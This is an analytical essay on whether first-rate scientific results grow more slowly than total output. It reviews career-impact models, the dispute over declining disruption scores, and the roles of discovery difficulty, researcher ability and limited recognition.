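Sinatra and colleagues first tried to explain careers by luck and output alone, with everyone drawing papers from the same distribution. This model failed because some scientists did consistently better than others with the same number of papers. They therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, Q:

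citations = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck and follows the same distribution for every scientist. Q measures how much a scientist typically makes of a project, and it is stable. For 95% of scientists with at least 50 papers, chance could explain the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers. Luck still varies much more than Q, and with the fitted values it accounts for about four fifths of the variance in the logarithm of citations.

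The table shows what happens when two scientists who have written 100 papers each, one with a Q of 1.2 and the other with a Q of 10, double their output. The figures for the best paper come from Sinatra and colleagues, and those in the last column follow from their fitted distribution of luck.

| Scientist | Papers | Citations of the best paper | Expected number of papers with at least 200 citations |
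|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 1.2 | 100 | 30 | 0.0007 |
| Q = 1.2 | 200 | 37 | 0.0014 |
| Q = 10 | 100 | 250 | 1.6 |
| Q = 10 | 200 | Over 300 | 3.1 |

Sinatra and colleagues conclude that high output alone has only a limited effect on the chance of high-impact work. That is true of the best paper, which improves by only 20 to 25% for either scientist. But the expected number of papers with more than 200 citations doubles for both, as the equal-odds rule predicts. The high-Q scientist needs about 64 papers for each such hit and the low-Q scientist about 150,000, although the larger number is only a rough guide because it depends on the far tail of a fitted curve.

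High-Q scientists also tend to publish slightly more, which could explain why prolific researchers in some Swedish fields had a disproportionately high number of top papers.

Q may reflect something other than talent. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know how far it depends on education, institution or the size of the research community. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which authors copy citations from one another at random could also explain why some scientists have many highly cited papers. If Q comes from good laboratories, a government could in principle give new recruits a high Q by paying for more such laboratories, but if it comes from rare ability, expansion may bring in people with a lower Q.

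The model also leaves out changes within a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) finds that the model explains differences between scientists well but does not account for periods when a scientist does unusually good work. These hot streaks are compatible with the random-impact rule if they are equally likely to begin at any point in a career.

### From careers to science as a whole

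Science would produce twice as many hits if every scientist wrote twice as many papers with the same Q and the same luck, or if the number of scientists doubled and the newcomers had the same mix of Q as existing scientists. But if a profession of scientists with a Q of 10 doubled by recruiting only people with a Q of 1.2, the number of papers above 200 citations would rise by less than 0.1%. The equal-odds rule could hold in every career while the share of papers with first-rate results fell sharply across the profession. The case for proportional returns therefore depends on who the newcomers are, and Cole and Meyer's evidence about them comes from a test that most recruits could pass.

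Another difficulty is that Sandström and van den Besselaar define hits as a fixed top percentage of each field's papers, so the number of hits has to grow with the literature. The Swedish data show how hits are split between prolific and less prolific researchers, but not whether the total keeps pace with output.

The random-impact rule might seem to avoid this problem, since it is based on actual citation counts over careers lasting decades. At the growth rate since 1952, the literature quadruples in 28 years. Over a career of that length, the chance that a new paper is first-rate would halve under square-root returns and fall to a quarter under logarithmic returns. In either case, physicists' best papers should cluster early in their publication sequence, but Sinatra and colleagues found that they do not.

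This is not strong evidence for proportional returns, because citations don't measure importance by a fixed standard. Authors fill their reference lists whether or not recent work is any good. If the lists stay the same length and the literature grows steadily, the average paper receives the same number of citations however important its findings are. Citation counts can therefore fail to show a decline in importance across all papers.

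Scientists also share a stock of problems. One chemist who doubles her output hardly reduces what is left for others to find, but if all chemists double theirs, more of them will make the same discoveries.

### When the odds change

In *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers*, Li, Livan and Righi (2023) repeated the shuffling test with a different measure of quality, the disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier papers it built on. Their sample contained 27,641 computer scientists and 34,527 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. In both fields, the most disruptive paper came earlier than it would have in a random order.

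We would expect this if disruptive work were becoming harder to produce. Scientists who peaked in more recent years had lower peak scores. Once Li and colleagues allowed for the calendar year, peaks later in a career were higher, so age alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

They also found that scientists who published more than usual around their peak year had lower disruption scores but more citations. The models explained only 7 to 14% of the variation in disruption and about 1% or less of the variation in citations, so the link with citations in particular is very weak. Still, even if all papers are equally likely to be highly cited, they may not be equally likely to change the direction of a field.

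*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of important results did not always track the number of papers, even when importance was measured by citations. The study followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines for five years before and after they gained tenure, a permanent post. It counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its year and subfield. The hit rate was lower after tenure, and the number of hits per year generally fell too. In biology, chemistry and other laboratory sciences, scientists kept publishing at close to their peak rate while their number of hits declined.

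Their most cited papers also tended to come before tenure, contrary to the random-impact rule, though the rule did hold in several comparison groups of researchers not on the tenure track. Tripodi and colleagues think academics do their most influential work before the tenure decision because they could lose their jobs. Afterwards they take up more novel and riskier topics, so they may have fewer hits partly because they are attempting something more ambitious. In any case, the odds of a hit depend on why people are writing papers, and they can change within a single career.

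This matters most when scientists write papers to raise their publication counts. Li and colleagues mention "salami slicing", the practice of splitting one study into several papers. Suppose a scientist has 20 papers, one of which reports an important discovery. If she had split each study in two, she would have 40 papers and the same discovery. The equal-odds rule would predict two discoveries, because the rule counts each extra paper as a new attempt.

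It is unclear how much slicing has contributed to the growth of science. Michalska-Smith and Allesina report that the annual output of National Academy members has risen by about one paper every 12 years, but some of that may come from longer author lists. Sandström and van den Besselaar cite research that found no long-run rise in output per researcher after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors. On that evidence, most past growth came from more people doing research, so past hit rates would be a poor guide to what would happen if the same people published far more.

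## Does the historical record fit a logarithm?

Showing how the number of first-rate results grew as science expanded requires a count made by the same standard over a long period of growth. Studies of careers, or of papers from a single period, cannot provide this.

If output grows at a steady percentage rate, the return curves are easy to tell apart in principle by comparing the first and second halves of the period. Under logarithmic returns, both halves contain the same number of first-rate results, while under every other curve considered so far the second half contains more. If output grows a hundredfold overall, and so tenfold in each half, the second half should have 10 times as many first-rate results as the first under proportional returns, 3.2 times as many under square-root returns, and 1.8 times as many under fourth-root returns (a power of 1/4).

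### How much growth a test needs

When first-rate results are rare, chance makes it hard to tell a logarithm from a power law. If a record contains 100 such results and returns are logarithmic, we expect 50 in each half, with a standard deviation of five, so a split of 55 to 45 would not be unusual. We can distinguish a power law only if it predicts at least 60 in the second half, which is two standard deviations above an even split and 1.5 times as many as in the first half. If output grows by a factor G over the whole record and the exponent is a, this ratio is G to the power a/2. For a fourth-root law, G must therefore be at least 1.5 to the power 8, or about 26.

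The table gives the growth in output needed to tell a logarithm from three power laws.

| First-rate results in the record | Square root | Fourth root | Power of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30-fold | 880-fold | 23 million-fold |
| 100 | 5-fold | 26-fold | 3,300-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 13-fold |

These are minimum figures, because even with that much growth, chance would hide the difference about half the time. At the growth rate since 1952, output takes about 65 years to grow 26-fold and about 165 years to grow 3,300-fold.

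A historian with a list of 25 great discoveries is therefore unlikely to be able to tell a logarithm from a fourth root. A longer list helps, but it has to include lesser discoveries, which Rescher expected to follow a power law rather than a logarithm. Bias in the list can distort the result as much as chance. Suppose historians are 1.5 times as likely to recognize a great discovery from the first half of the record as one from the second half, perhaps because its importance has had longer to become clear. Fourth-root growth over a 26-fold rise in output will then look exactly like a logarithm.

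### Leading mathematicians and physicists

The most direct test of Rescher's law is Wagner-Döbler's *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, which compares the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. His sources include the Catalogue of Scientific Papers (an index of the century's journal articles) and Gascoigne's historical catalogue of scientists, which is the more likely source of the leading names.

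The logarithm fitted both mathematics and physics, except in the early phases, when a square root fitted better. This similarity counts against Rescher's explanation, the rising cost of instruments, because mathematicians of the time needed little more than paper.

A single logarithmic law could explain the change from a square root to a logarithm, because a logarithm is steep at first and then flattens, so a young discipline can look as if it follows a square root. Suppose the number of first-rate contributors grows as the logarithm of a discipline's size relative to its size at the start. The percentage growth in contributors then matches that of a square root when the discipline is about seven times its original size, a fourth root at about 55 times and a tenth root at about 22,000 times.

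Counting people also ignores how many discoveries each of them made, so a mathematician with one great theorem counts as much as Gauss. If leading scientists each made more first-rate findings as the century went on, the number of such findings grew faster than the number of people who made them.

One of the paper's notes checks Rescher's quality levels against two numbers, 2,286 and 90, apparently a total and the part of it that met a higher standard. The square root of 2,286 is about 48 and its three-quarters power is about 331. The 90 lies between them, so it fits an intermediate quality level with an exponent of about 0.58.

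This is a weak test, because different growth laws can fit a single pair of numbers. A logarithm fits exactly if we multiply it by 11.6, and proportional returns do too if 3.9% of the total meets the standard. The comparison also assumes that the constant in front of each power is exactly one. If it were two, the square-root law would predict 96 and fit well.

Wagner-Döbler also found that the number of first-rate contributors added with a given percentage increase in manpower fluctuated strongly, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Some fluctuation is inevitable when the numbers are small. If 90 first-rate people appeared over a century, an average of nine per decade, chance alone would typically make the count for a decade differ from nine by about three.

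Real cycles would make the curves harder to tell apart. If they doubled the scatter, 100 first-rate results would separate the curves only as well as 25 do in the table, and output would have to grow 880-fold to distinguish a logarithm from a fourth root. At the rates that Bornmann and colleagues estimated, the whole scientific literature grew only about a hundredfold in the nineteenth century. That growth is enough to count against a square root in the later phases, but a fourth root could have produced much the same record as a logarithm.

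New theorems, formulas and axioms showed constant or increasing returns through the century, while returns measured by leading mathematicians diminished. Rescher could accept this, since he expected routine results to keep pace with output. But part of the difference may arise because a first-rate mathematician has to stand out from other mathematicians, so that standard moves with the field, whereas the standard for a new theorem stays fixed: it has to be true and new.

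Wagner-Döbler cites earlier studies that looked for similar patterns, including Kenneth May's on the growth and quality of the mathematical literature (1968), Bentley Glass's on milestones in biology (1979) and Franz Stuhlhofer's on whether knowledge grows at different rates at different quality levels (1986). In 1991 the economists Holub, Tappeiner and Eberharter called the idea that the number of important papers grows more slowly than the total "the iron law of important articles".

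Any list of milestones depends on who draws it up. An author who gives each decade about the same number of entries will find logarithmic returns regardless of how many major findings each decade produced, and prizes awarded in fixed numbers have the same problem.

### Concepts in the titles of papers

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) counted the distinct concepts in the titles of 20 million physics, astronomy and biomedicine papers instead of using lists of great names. She treated phrases of up to three words as concepts, so "mass-energy equivalence" counts separately from "mass" and "energy". Because a larger literature contains more distinct phrases, she counted the distinct phrases in samples of a fixed size, 10,000 phrases from roughly 3,000 papers.

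The method is precise enough that when she replaced 1 or 2% of the astronomy papers in a sample with papers from another field, the count changed by more than chance would explain. A spike in 1963 turned out to come from 46 medical papers that a database had filed under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

Over periods of 60 to 120 years, the number of papers published each year rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of distinct concepts in a sample rose only a few times over. Milojević concludes that the territory of science expands linearly while the literature grows exponentially, and notes that textbooks and graduate courses have not grown exponentially either. Read this way, her result would support Rescher.

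But a sample of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 distinct ones. If 3,000 were distinct at the start, the count could rise 3.3-fold at most, however fast science grew. The count measures how varied a fixed number of papers is, not how many concepts science has accumulated in total. The rise means that 3,000 recent papers cover a wider range of topics than 3,000 early ones did, although recent authors have far more colleagues whose topics they might repeat. If growth had mostly added papers on the same topics, variety would have fallen.

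A new phrase isn't necessarily an important discovery. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) objects that the count gives a phrase found in many titles the same weight as a rare and more informative one. It still found the same broad pattern in computational linguistics, where the number of papers grew exponentially and the variety in each sample grew more slowly.

In physics, variety did not closely follow even the logarithm of output. The number of papers fell by four fifths during the Second World War without any loss of variety, and variety grew fastest in the 1970s, when output was stagnant. Milojević links the rapid expansion that began in the late 1950s to the money and recruits that followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. By 2009 variety was growing more slowly than at any time in the previous 50 years, although the number of papers was still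 growing exponentially.

Papers by larger teams also cover a narrower range of concepts. In physics and astronomy, papers by teams of ten have about 85% of the variety of the whole field, and physics papers with more than 100 authors have only 35%. Adding papers from large teams to a sample of papers by single authors reduced its variety, so the large teams were not working on a separate set of concepts. Their papers may still be more important, as a particle discovery by a thousand authors can be, but a count of concepts does not measure importance.

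### The number of disruptive papers

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for work that changed the direction of a field. They scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010 with the CD index, a form of the disruption score that Li, Livan and Righi used to study careers. The index uses three counts of papers published in the following five years. F is the number that cite the scored paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper.

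CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later authors cited it without also citing the models it replaced. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because later authors also cited the theorems it used. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

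The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant, even though the fields producing them changed a good deal.

The steady yearly number of highly disruptive papers matters more for the shape of returns than the falling average. Rescher predicted a constant number of first-rate results a year while output grew exponentially. Popular Science's *‘Disruptive’ science is slowing* reports about 16,000 medical papers in 1945 and more than 510,000 in 2010, a 32-fold rise. With that much growth, the yearly number of highly disruptive papers would have risen 5.7-fold under square-root returns, 2.4-fold under fourth-root returns and 1.4-fold with an exponent of 0.1. The sample is so large that chance hardly matters. Taken at face value, the steady count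 rules out the square root and the fourth root, and only a power law with a very small exponent would be hard to distinguish from a logarithm.

Park and colleagues suggest that science may have a fixed "carrying capacity" for highly disruptive work, which would make the number hard to raise. They also consider the more hopeful possibility that the number depends on where funders and scientists direct their attention and on which problems are ripe for a breakthrough, since different fields lead at different times.

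"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" cites changes in language as evidence that average disruptiveness fell. Between 1945 and 2010, the ratio of distinct words to all words in paper titles fell by 76.5 to 88%, depending on the field. But this ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows. If the number of distinct words grew as the square root of the total, a 32-fold increase in text would cut the ratio by 82% even if papers remained just as inventive. Milojević used samples of a fixed size to avoid this problem, and found that variety rose over the same decades.

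### Papers without references

If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with perfect scores in the data behind the 2023 study. A bug in plotting software had dropped them from a chart of the scores, but they still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues left them out, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

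Holst and colleagues looked up the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had perfect scores and no recorded references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Perfect-scoring records with no recorded references made up a larger share of the older literature. If 40% of a field's records wrongly score 1 and the rest average zero, the field's average score is 0.40. If the errors then fall to 4%, the average drops to 0.04 without any change in the research.

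The critics drew their sample from SciSciNet, a free alternative to the Web of Science database that the original study used. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet was a poor substitute. About a fifth of the records they could match to another database were not research. The critics' data included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references to record. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which correctly listed references for 45 of them.

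This answers the figure of 93% well, but 4.3% of the papers in the Web of Science data still have a perfect score, and some deserve it. Park and colleagues point out that Dennis Gabor's paper on the invention of holography and the 1935 paper that introduced the puzzle of quantum entanglement cited nothing, so excluding every paper without references would remove some real breakthroughs.

They also ran the critics' statistical model, which accounts separately for papers without references, on the Web of Science data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

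The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their language suggests. The original falls ranged from about 0.2 in medicine to nearly 0.5 in the social sciences, so a fall of 0.082 is between a sixth and two fifths as large. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changing citation habits. But it suggests that Holst and colleagues are right that most of the measured decline was not caused by research becoming less disruptive, and that their opponents are right that some decline remains.

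Even the remainder may contain errors. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that the index also inflates the scores of papers with very few recorded references. Adjusting for papers with no recorded references does not correct the score of a paper that cites thirty works but has only two of them on record.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title, which now says artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still says almost the entire decline disappears, but adds that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. In September, Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, called the dispute unsettled and blamed part of the trouble on the Web of Science, whose owners did not let the original team share its data. By October, Curry (2026),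 in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise.

### Longer reference lists

Authors also cite far more papers than they used to, a problem that better records would not remove. The average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists push disruption scores towards zero because they increase the number of later papers that happen to cite one of a paper's references.

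Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the scored paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 40 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 20)/120, or 0.33. If reference lists become four times as long and the number of papers citing only the references grows to 160, the score drops to (60 − 20)/240, or 0.17, although the same number of authors treat the scored paper as a fresh start.

Petersen and colleagues tested this with a simulated literature in which both the number of papers and the length of their reference lists grew exponentially. The average score declined much as it had in the 2023 study. When they stopped the lists from growing but let the number of papers keep growing, the decline reversed. The simulation did not include differences in the quality of papers, so worse research could not have caused the simulated decline.

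They also compared *PNAS* articles from 2011 to 2015 that appeared in print with those that appeared in a longer online format, which had 39% more references on average. The two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations, but scores in the longer format were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole difference.

A further analysis of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 adjusted for reference lists, citations and team size. It found that disruptiveness rose by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, which it describes as the level of noise. The period is a poor test of the original claim, since the steepest declines came much earlier. The analysis also included only papers with at least ten references, a rule that would exclude Watson and Crick's paper, which had six.

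The 2025 reply gives a partial answer by using a version of the index that leaves out R, the papers that cite only the references. In the example above, this score is 40/80, or 0.5, in both cases. It also declined over time in the real literature, but stayed flat when Park and colleagues shuffled the citations at random. Petersen and colleagues object that self-citation and other habits can lower this version too, by making authors more likely to cite a paper together with its references. The remaining decline could therefore reflect changes in research, in citation habits or in both.

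### What the dispute means for the steady count

The argument has mostly been about the average score, but the same problems affect the number of highly disruptive papers. Park and colleagues counted about five million papers with scores of zero or more, and the 972,161 perfect scores are roughly a fifth of these. The proportion must be higher among papers with scores above 0.25, the group they call the most disruptive. If the number of faulty records stayed about the same each year while the literature grew, those records would help keep the count of apparent breakthroughs steady.

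Longer reference lists bias the count downward. The paper in the example would pass a threshold of 0.25 with short lists and fail it with long ones, so the index misses more disruptive papers in later years. If it missed none in 1945 and nearly three fifths of them by 2010, the true yearly number would have risen about 2.4-fold while the literature grew 32-fold, which is what a fourth root predicts. The steady count is still evidence of thinning, because the index would have to miss 97% of later breakthroughs to hide 32-fold growth, but it is much weaker evidence that the curve is a logarithm.

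A high score may not indicate a breakthrough. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a reassessment by Jens Newig and 13 co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore each other. The average score began highest and fell furthest in the social sciences.

Results vary by field. Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as artificial intelligence and fetal surgery. This counts against the view that the index falls automatically wherever a literature grows, and it fits Rescher's narrower claim about mature branches of science.

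The trend in important patents depends heavily on how they are measured. By the CD index, the yearly number of highly disruptive American patents hardly changed between 1980 and 2010. By Kelly and colleagues' text-based measure, the yearly number of breakthrough patents rose about eightfold over much of the same period. The citation database begins in 1976 and omits references to older patents, which makes the earliest patents in it look more disruptive than they were. Petersen and colleagues report that when Macher and colleagues restored the missing references, most of the decline in the average CD score disappeared.

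## Why first-rate results thin out: nature, talent or recognition

Three things could explain why first-rate results make up a falling share of output, and even a perfect count of those results would not distinguish between them. Scientists may have made the most accessible discoveries first, leaving the harder ones for later. A growing profession may have had to recruit less able people. Or scientists may be making as many great discoveries per paper as ever, but readers, prize committees and textbook authors can recognize only a few of them.

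All three explanations can produce the same curve, and more than one may be true. Two experiments would help to distinguish between them, though no one has run either for science as a whole.

| Explanation | If equally able researchers did twice as much work | If experts reread a random sample of neglected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Less than twice as many first-rate results | They would find few first-rate results |
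| Talent | Twice as many | They would find few |
| Recognition | Twice as many, but readers would miss a larger share | They would find many |

### Nature: the accessible discoveries go first

In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the discoveries of two chemical elements. In 1669, the alchemist Hennig Brand found phosphorus in urine. To make element 117, physicists needed an unstable form of berkelium from Tennessee. One Russian laboratory mounted the berkelium on titanium, and another bombarded it with a rare form of calcium, producing the new element, which lasted a few milliseconds.

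Less able researchers can't explain this difference. A shortage of recognition can't either, because every element gets a place in the periodic table. But elements suit the argument unusually well, since the list of stable ones is short and the rest are hard to make. Most fields have no such list, and a new instrument or theory can make a difficult discovery easy.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern across industries, products and firms. They divide the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it, and call the result research productivity. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Each researcher therefore contributes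 less than an eighteenth as much.

This calculation values a discovery by the percentage improvement it brings. Michael Webb, one of the economists behind the study, defended that choice at a conference Alexander attended. A new material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip holds a hundred or a million. On this view, chip research has produced the same number of equal percentage gains each year while its workforce has grown to 18 times its former size. If each researcher still writes as many papers as before, the number of these gains per paper has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was.

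The conclusion reverses if we count transistors instead. The number on a chip grows 35% a year, or about 160,000-fold in 40 years, so each of today's researchers adds roughly 9,000 times as many as a researcher did in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Webb's answer is convincing for chips, where engineers keep improving one design, but less so for medicine, which is better judged by a fixed standard.

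*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes that a shortage of ideas explains slower growth. It compares firms' patents with their research inputs and labour productivity over four decades. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the relationship between a firm's patenting and its growth was fairly steady, but the growth that remained after allowing for patents declined. Dividing all growth by the number of researchers would make that decline look like a fall in research productivity, even if research had nothing to do with it. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

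This is a serious objection to estimates for whole firms and economies, but it does not affect the chip figures, which measure a physical quantity that kept growing at about the same rate. Patent counts also depend on the law and on how readily firms apply for patents, but an earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* looked at high-quality patents and found little evidence of a decline common to all firms.

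Alexander thinks, more generally, that steady progress from exponentially growing effort is the normal pattern, and that anything else would need explaining. By his account, the number of researchers in the United States has risen about 25-fold since 1930, while the economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would have reached 50% a year, enough to turn an income of $30,000 in 2000 into more than $40 million by 2018. Sport shows a similar pattern. The world had two marathons in 1900 and now has over 800, with five times as many people to run them, but records have not fallen any faster.

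If progress means percentage growth, these examples are strong evidence against proportional returns but weaker evidence against the other curves. With 25 times as many researchers, square-root returns would imply growth of 10% a year and fourth-root returns about 4.5%. Neither has happened, but an economic drag unrelated to research could hide fourth-root returns much more easily than square-root returns.

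Steady progress is also probably not normal over longer periods. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. Over the long run, that improvement has generally outpaced the growing difficulty, so growth has accelerated, and the slowdown of the last 50 years is an exception.

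Chips and elements are useful evidence because no committee decides how many of them to count. But they cannot separate nature from talent, since a less able workforce would also need more people to make the same progress. Separating the two requires following people whose ability stays constant, and Li, Livan and Righi's study of careers comes closest to this. They found that scientists' most disruptive papers come earlier than they would in a random order. Less able newcomers cannot cause a decline within the careers of people already in the field. However, disruption scores depend on what later authors cite, so a change in citation habits could also produce this pattern.

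### Talent: a larger profession may be a less able one

At the same conference, some participants argued that the best researchers join a field however small it is, so five geniuses and five careerists would make as much progress as five geniuses and 500,000 careerists. Alexander replies that the population has also grown and should have produced proportionally more geniuses. He estimates that the modern Western world has 100 times the population of the ancient Greek world and perhaps ten times the share of scientists, which gives 1,000 times as many scientists. Recruiting a larger share of the population could lower scientists' average ability, but a hundredfold increase in population should still bring about 100 times as many great discoveries. Alexander doubts that discoveries have increased that much, though he is judging by impression, and his list of Greek achievements covers several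 centuries.

His reply shows that the talent explanation requires average ability to fall. That happens only when research takes a larger share of the population, or more exactly, when the people it adds are worse at research than those already there. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how far this happened in the United States. They define researchers as college graduates in scientific, engineering and related occupations whose main activity is research or development. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers rose from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force. Graduates rose even faster, from 10.5% to 37%, so a graduate became less likely to go into research.

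In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they would be at research and how good they would be at other graduate jobs. Everyone chooses the path that offers them most. Since no survey records research ability, Ekerdt and Wu infer it from two patterns in earnings:

- Earnings became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates as the two groups grew, as we would expect if the newcomers were less able.
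- Researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. Other graduates who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than those who stayed where they were.

People who switch are presumably those for whom the choice was close. The first half of the second pattern therefore suggests that people for whom research is a close choice are less able than the average researcher.

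Ekerdt and Wu conclude that average research ability fell by 48.9%. Nearly all the decline came from the expansion of college education. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised average ability, because research took a smaller and better-suited share of graduates. In their 2026 appendix, which uses data up to 2021, they find a fall of 52.6%.

Bloom and colleagues tried to adjust for differences in researchers' ability by dividing research spending by the average pay of male graduates. Ekerdt and Wu point out that average pay falls along with average ability, so the result is close to a head count.

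How much of the decline is then left to be explained by nature again depends on whether one uses percentages or absolute amounts. The table starts from Ekerdt and Wu's example rates, in which the number of researchers grows 2.6% a year and productivity grows 1.5% a year. Productivity here means what the economy produces from given inputs.

| What we count as research output | Change per researcher, 1960–2017 | Change after allowing for lower ability |
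|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth in productivity | −77% | −55% |
| Absolute increase in productivity | −46% | +6% |

Lower ability explains a little under half of the decline by the percentage measure (comparing logarithms) and all of it by the absolute measure. In absolute terms, a researcher as able as the average one in 1960 would add slightly more today than in 1960. The latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* uses the percentage measure to put the true decline at half of what earlier studies reported.

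The causes also differ in how long they last. Researchers' average ability stops falling once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce, but if accessible discoveries run out, research keeps getting harder. With a population growing 1% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's correction for this decline in ability raises a standard economic model's prediction of long-run income growth from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

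Ekerdt and Wu's estimate relies heavily on the assumption that selection caused the whole rise in inequality among graduates. Inequality also rose among workers without degrees, though by less, so there were probably other causes. Ekerdt and Wu argue that these were mostly specific to each group and that subtracting them could badly understate the fall in ability. Their model also assumes that workers differ only in ability. It leaves out able people whom discrimination kept out of science in 1960 and whose arrival would have raised the average.

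The appendix offers some evidence that does not depend on pay. It compares two long-running surveys of Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores on a military aptitude test, while other workers showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded PhD places. The Danish case is especially useful because the expansion resulted from a change in policy rather than in the science.

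Patent records support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. After adjusting for the year of each patent, inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. But among inventors patenting in the same year, those who started earlier have more experience, and the less successful of them may already have stopped patenting. Inventors may also need longer to master what earlier generations discovered, which would be a form of the nature explanation because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the people.

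Cole and Meyer, by contrast, found no fall in the share of capable recruits when American physics departments expanded in the 1960s. But they counted any physicist with at least one citation as capable, so average ability can fall a long way before many physicists fail their test.

Adding less able researchers may reduce the share of first-rate results more than it reduces average quality. Suppose 100 researchers make ten great discoveries between them, and then 500 people who are half as able join them and make none. Average ability falls by 42%, but the share of papers with great discoveries falls by 83%. If the best people were already in research, falling ability could therefore explain more of the decline in the share of first-rate results than of the decline in average productivity.

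To test the talent explanation against the other two, we could look for a country where research grew only because the population did. If talent is the whole explanation, first-rate results there should grow in proportion to the number of researchers. The 18 rich countries that Ekerdt and Wu examined don't allow this test, because the share of their population doing research doubled from 1980 to 2010.

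### Recognition: a limited number of places at the top

Rescher supported his claim of constant progress with the steady growth in Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and the size of textbooks. But the Nobel committees award one prize a year in each of physics, chemistry and medicine, with at most three winners. Even if prize-worthy discoveries rose from three a year to 300, the total number of prizes would still grow at the same rate. Scientific academies also limit how many members they elect, and a textbook can be only as long as a student has time to read.

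Alexander's textbook example has the same weakness. He imagines ten founders of psychology who discover ten insights, each worth a page in an introductory textbook, and asks whether we should expect today's 100,000 psychologists to discover 100,000. No textbook has that many pages. But even square-root returns would give 1,000 such insights per generation, which is also more than an introductory course could cover, so the textbook would look much the same whether returns were linear or square-root.

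Rescher could answer that rationing is part of what "first-rate" means, since he uses a moving standard. But then we can learn nothing from a steady count about whether discoveries have become harder to make.

The time that winners wait for a prize is hard to interpret because it could lengthen for two opposite reasons. There might be more worthy discoveries than prizes, so that a queue builds up, or committees might think recent work is weaker and go back to older discoveries.

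A limit on honours affects only how many findings are counted as first-rate, since patients benefit from a new drug whether or not its inventor wins a prize. A limit on attention could do more harm, because researchers cannot build on discoveries they never read about. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that attention becomes a limit when a field publishes too many papers a year. They propose two mechanisms. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a paper by how it relates to work they already know, so authors have less reason to try something unfamiliar. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field. They compare this to a sandpile, where a grain dropped on a settled pile can start an avalanche across all of it, but sand poured quickly causes small slides that interfere with each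 other.

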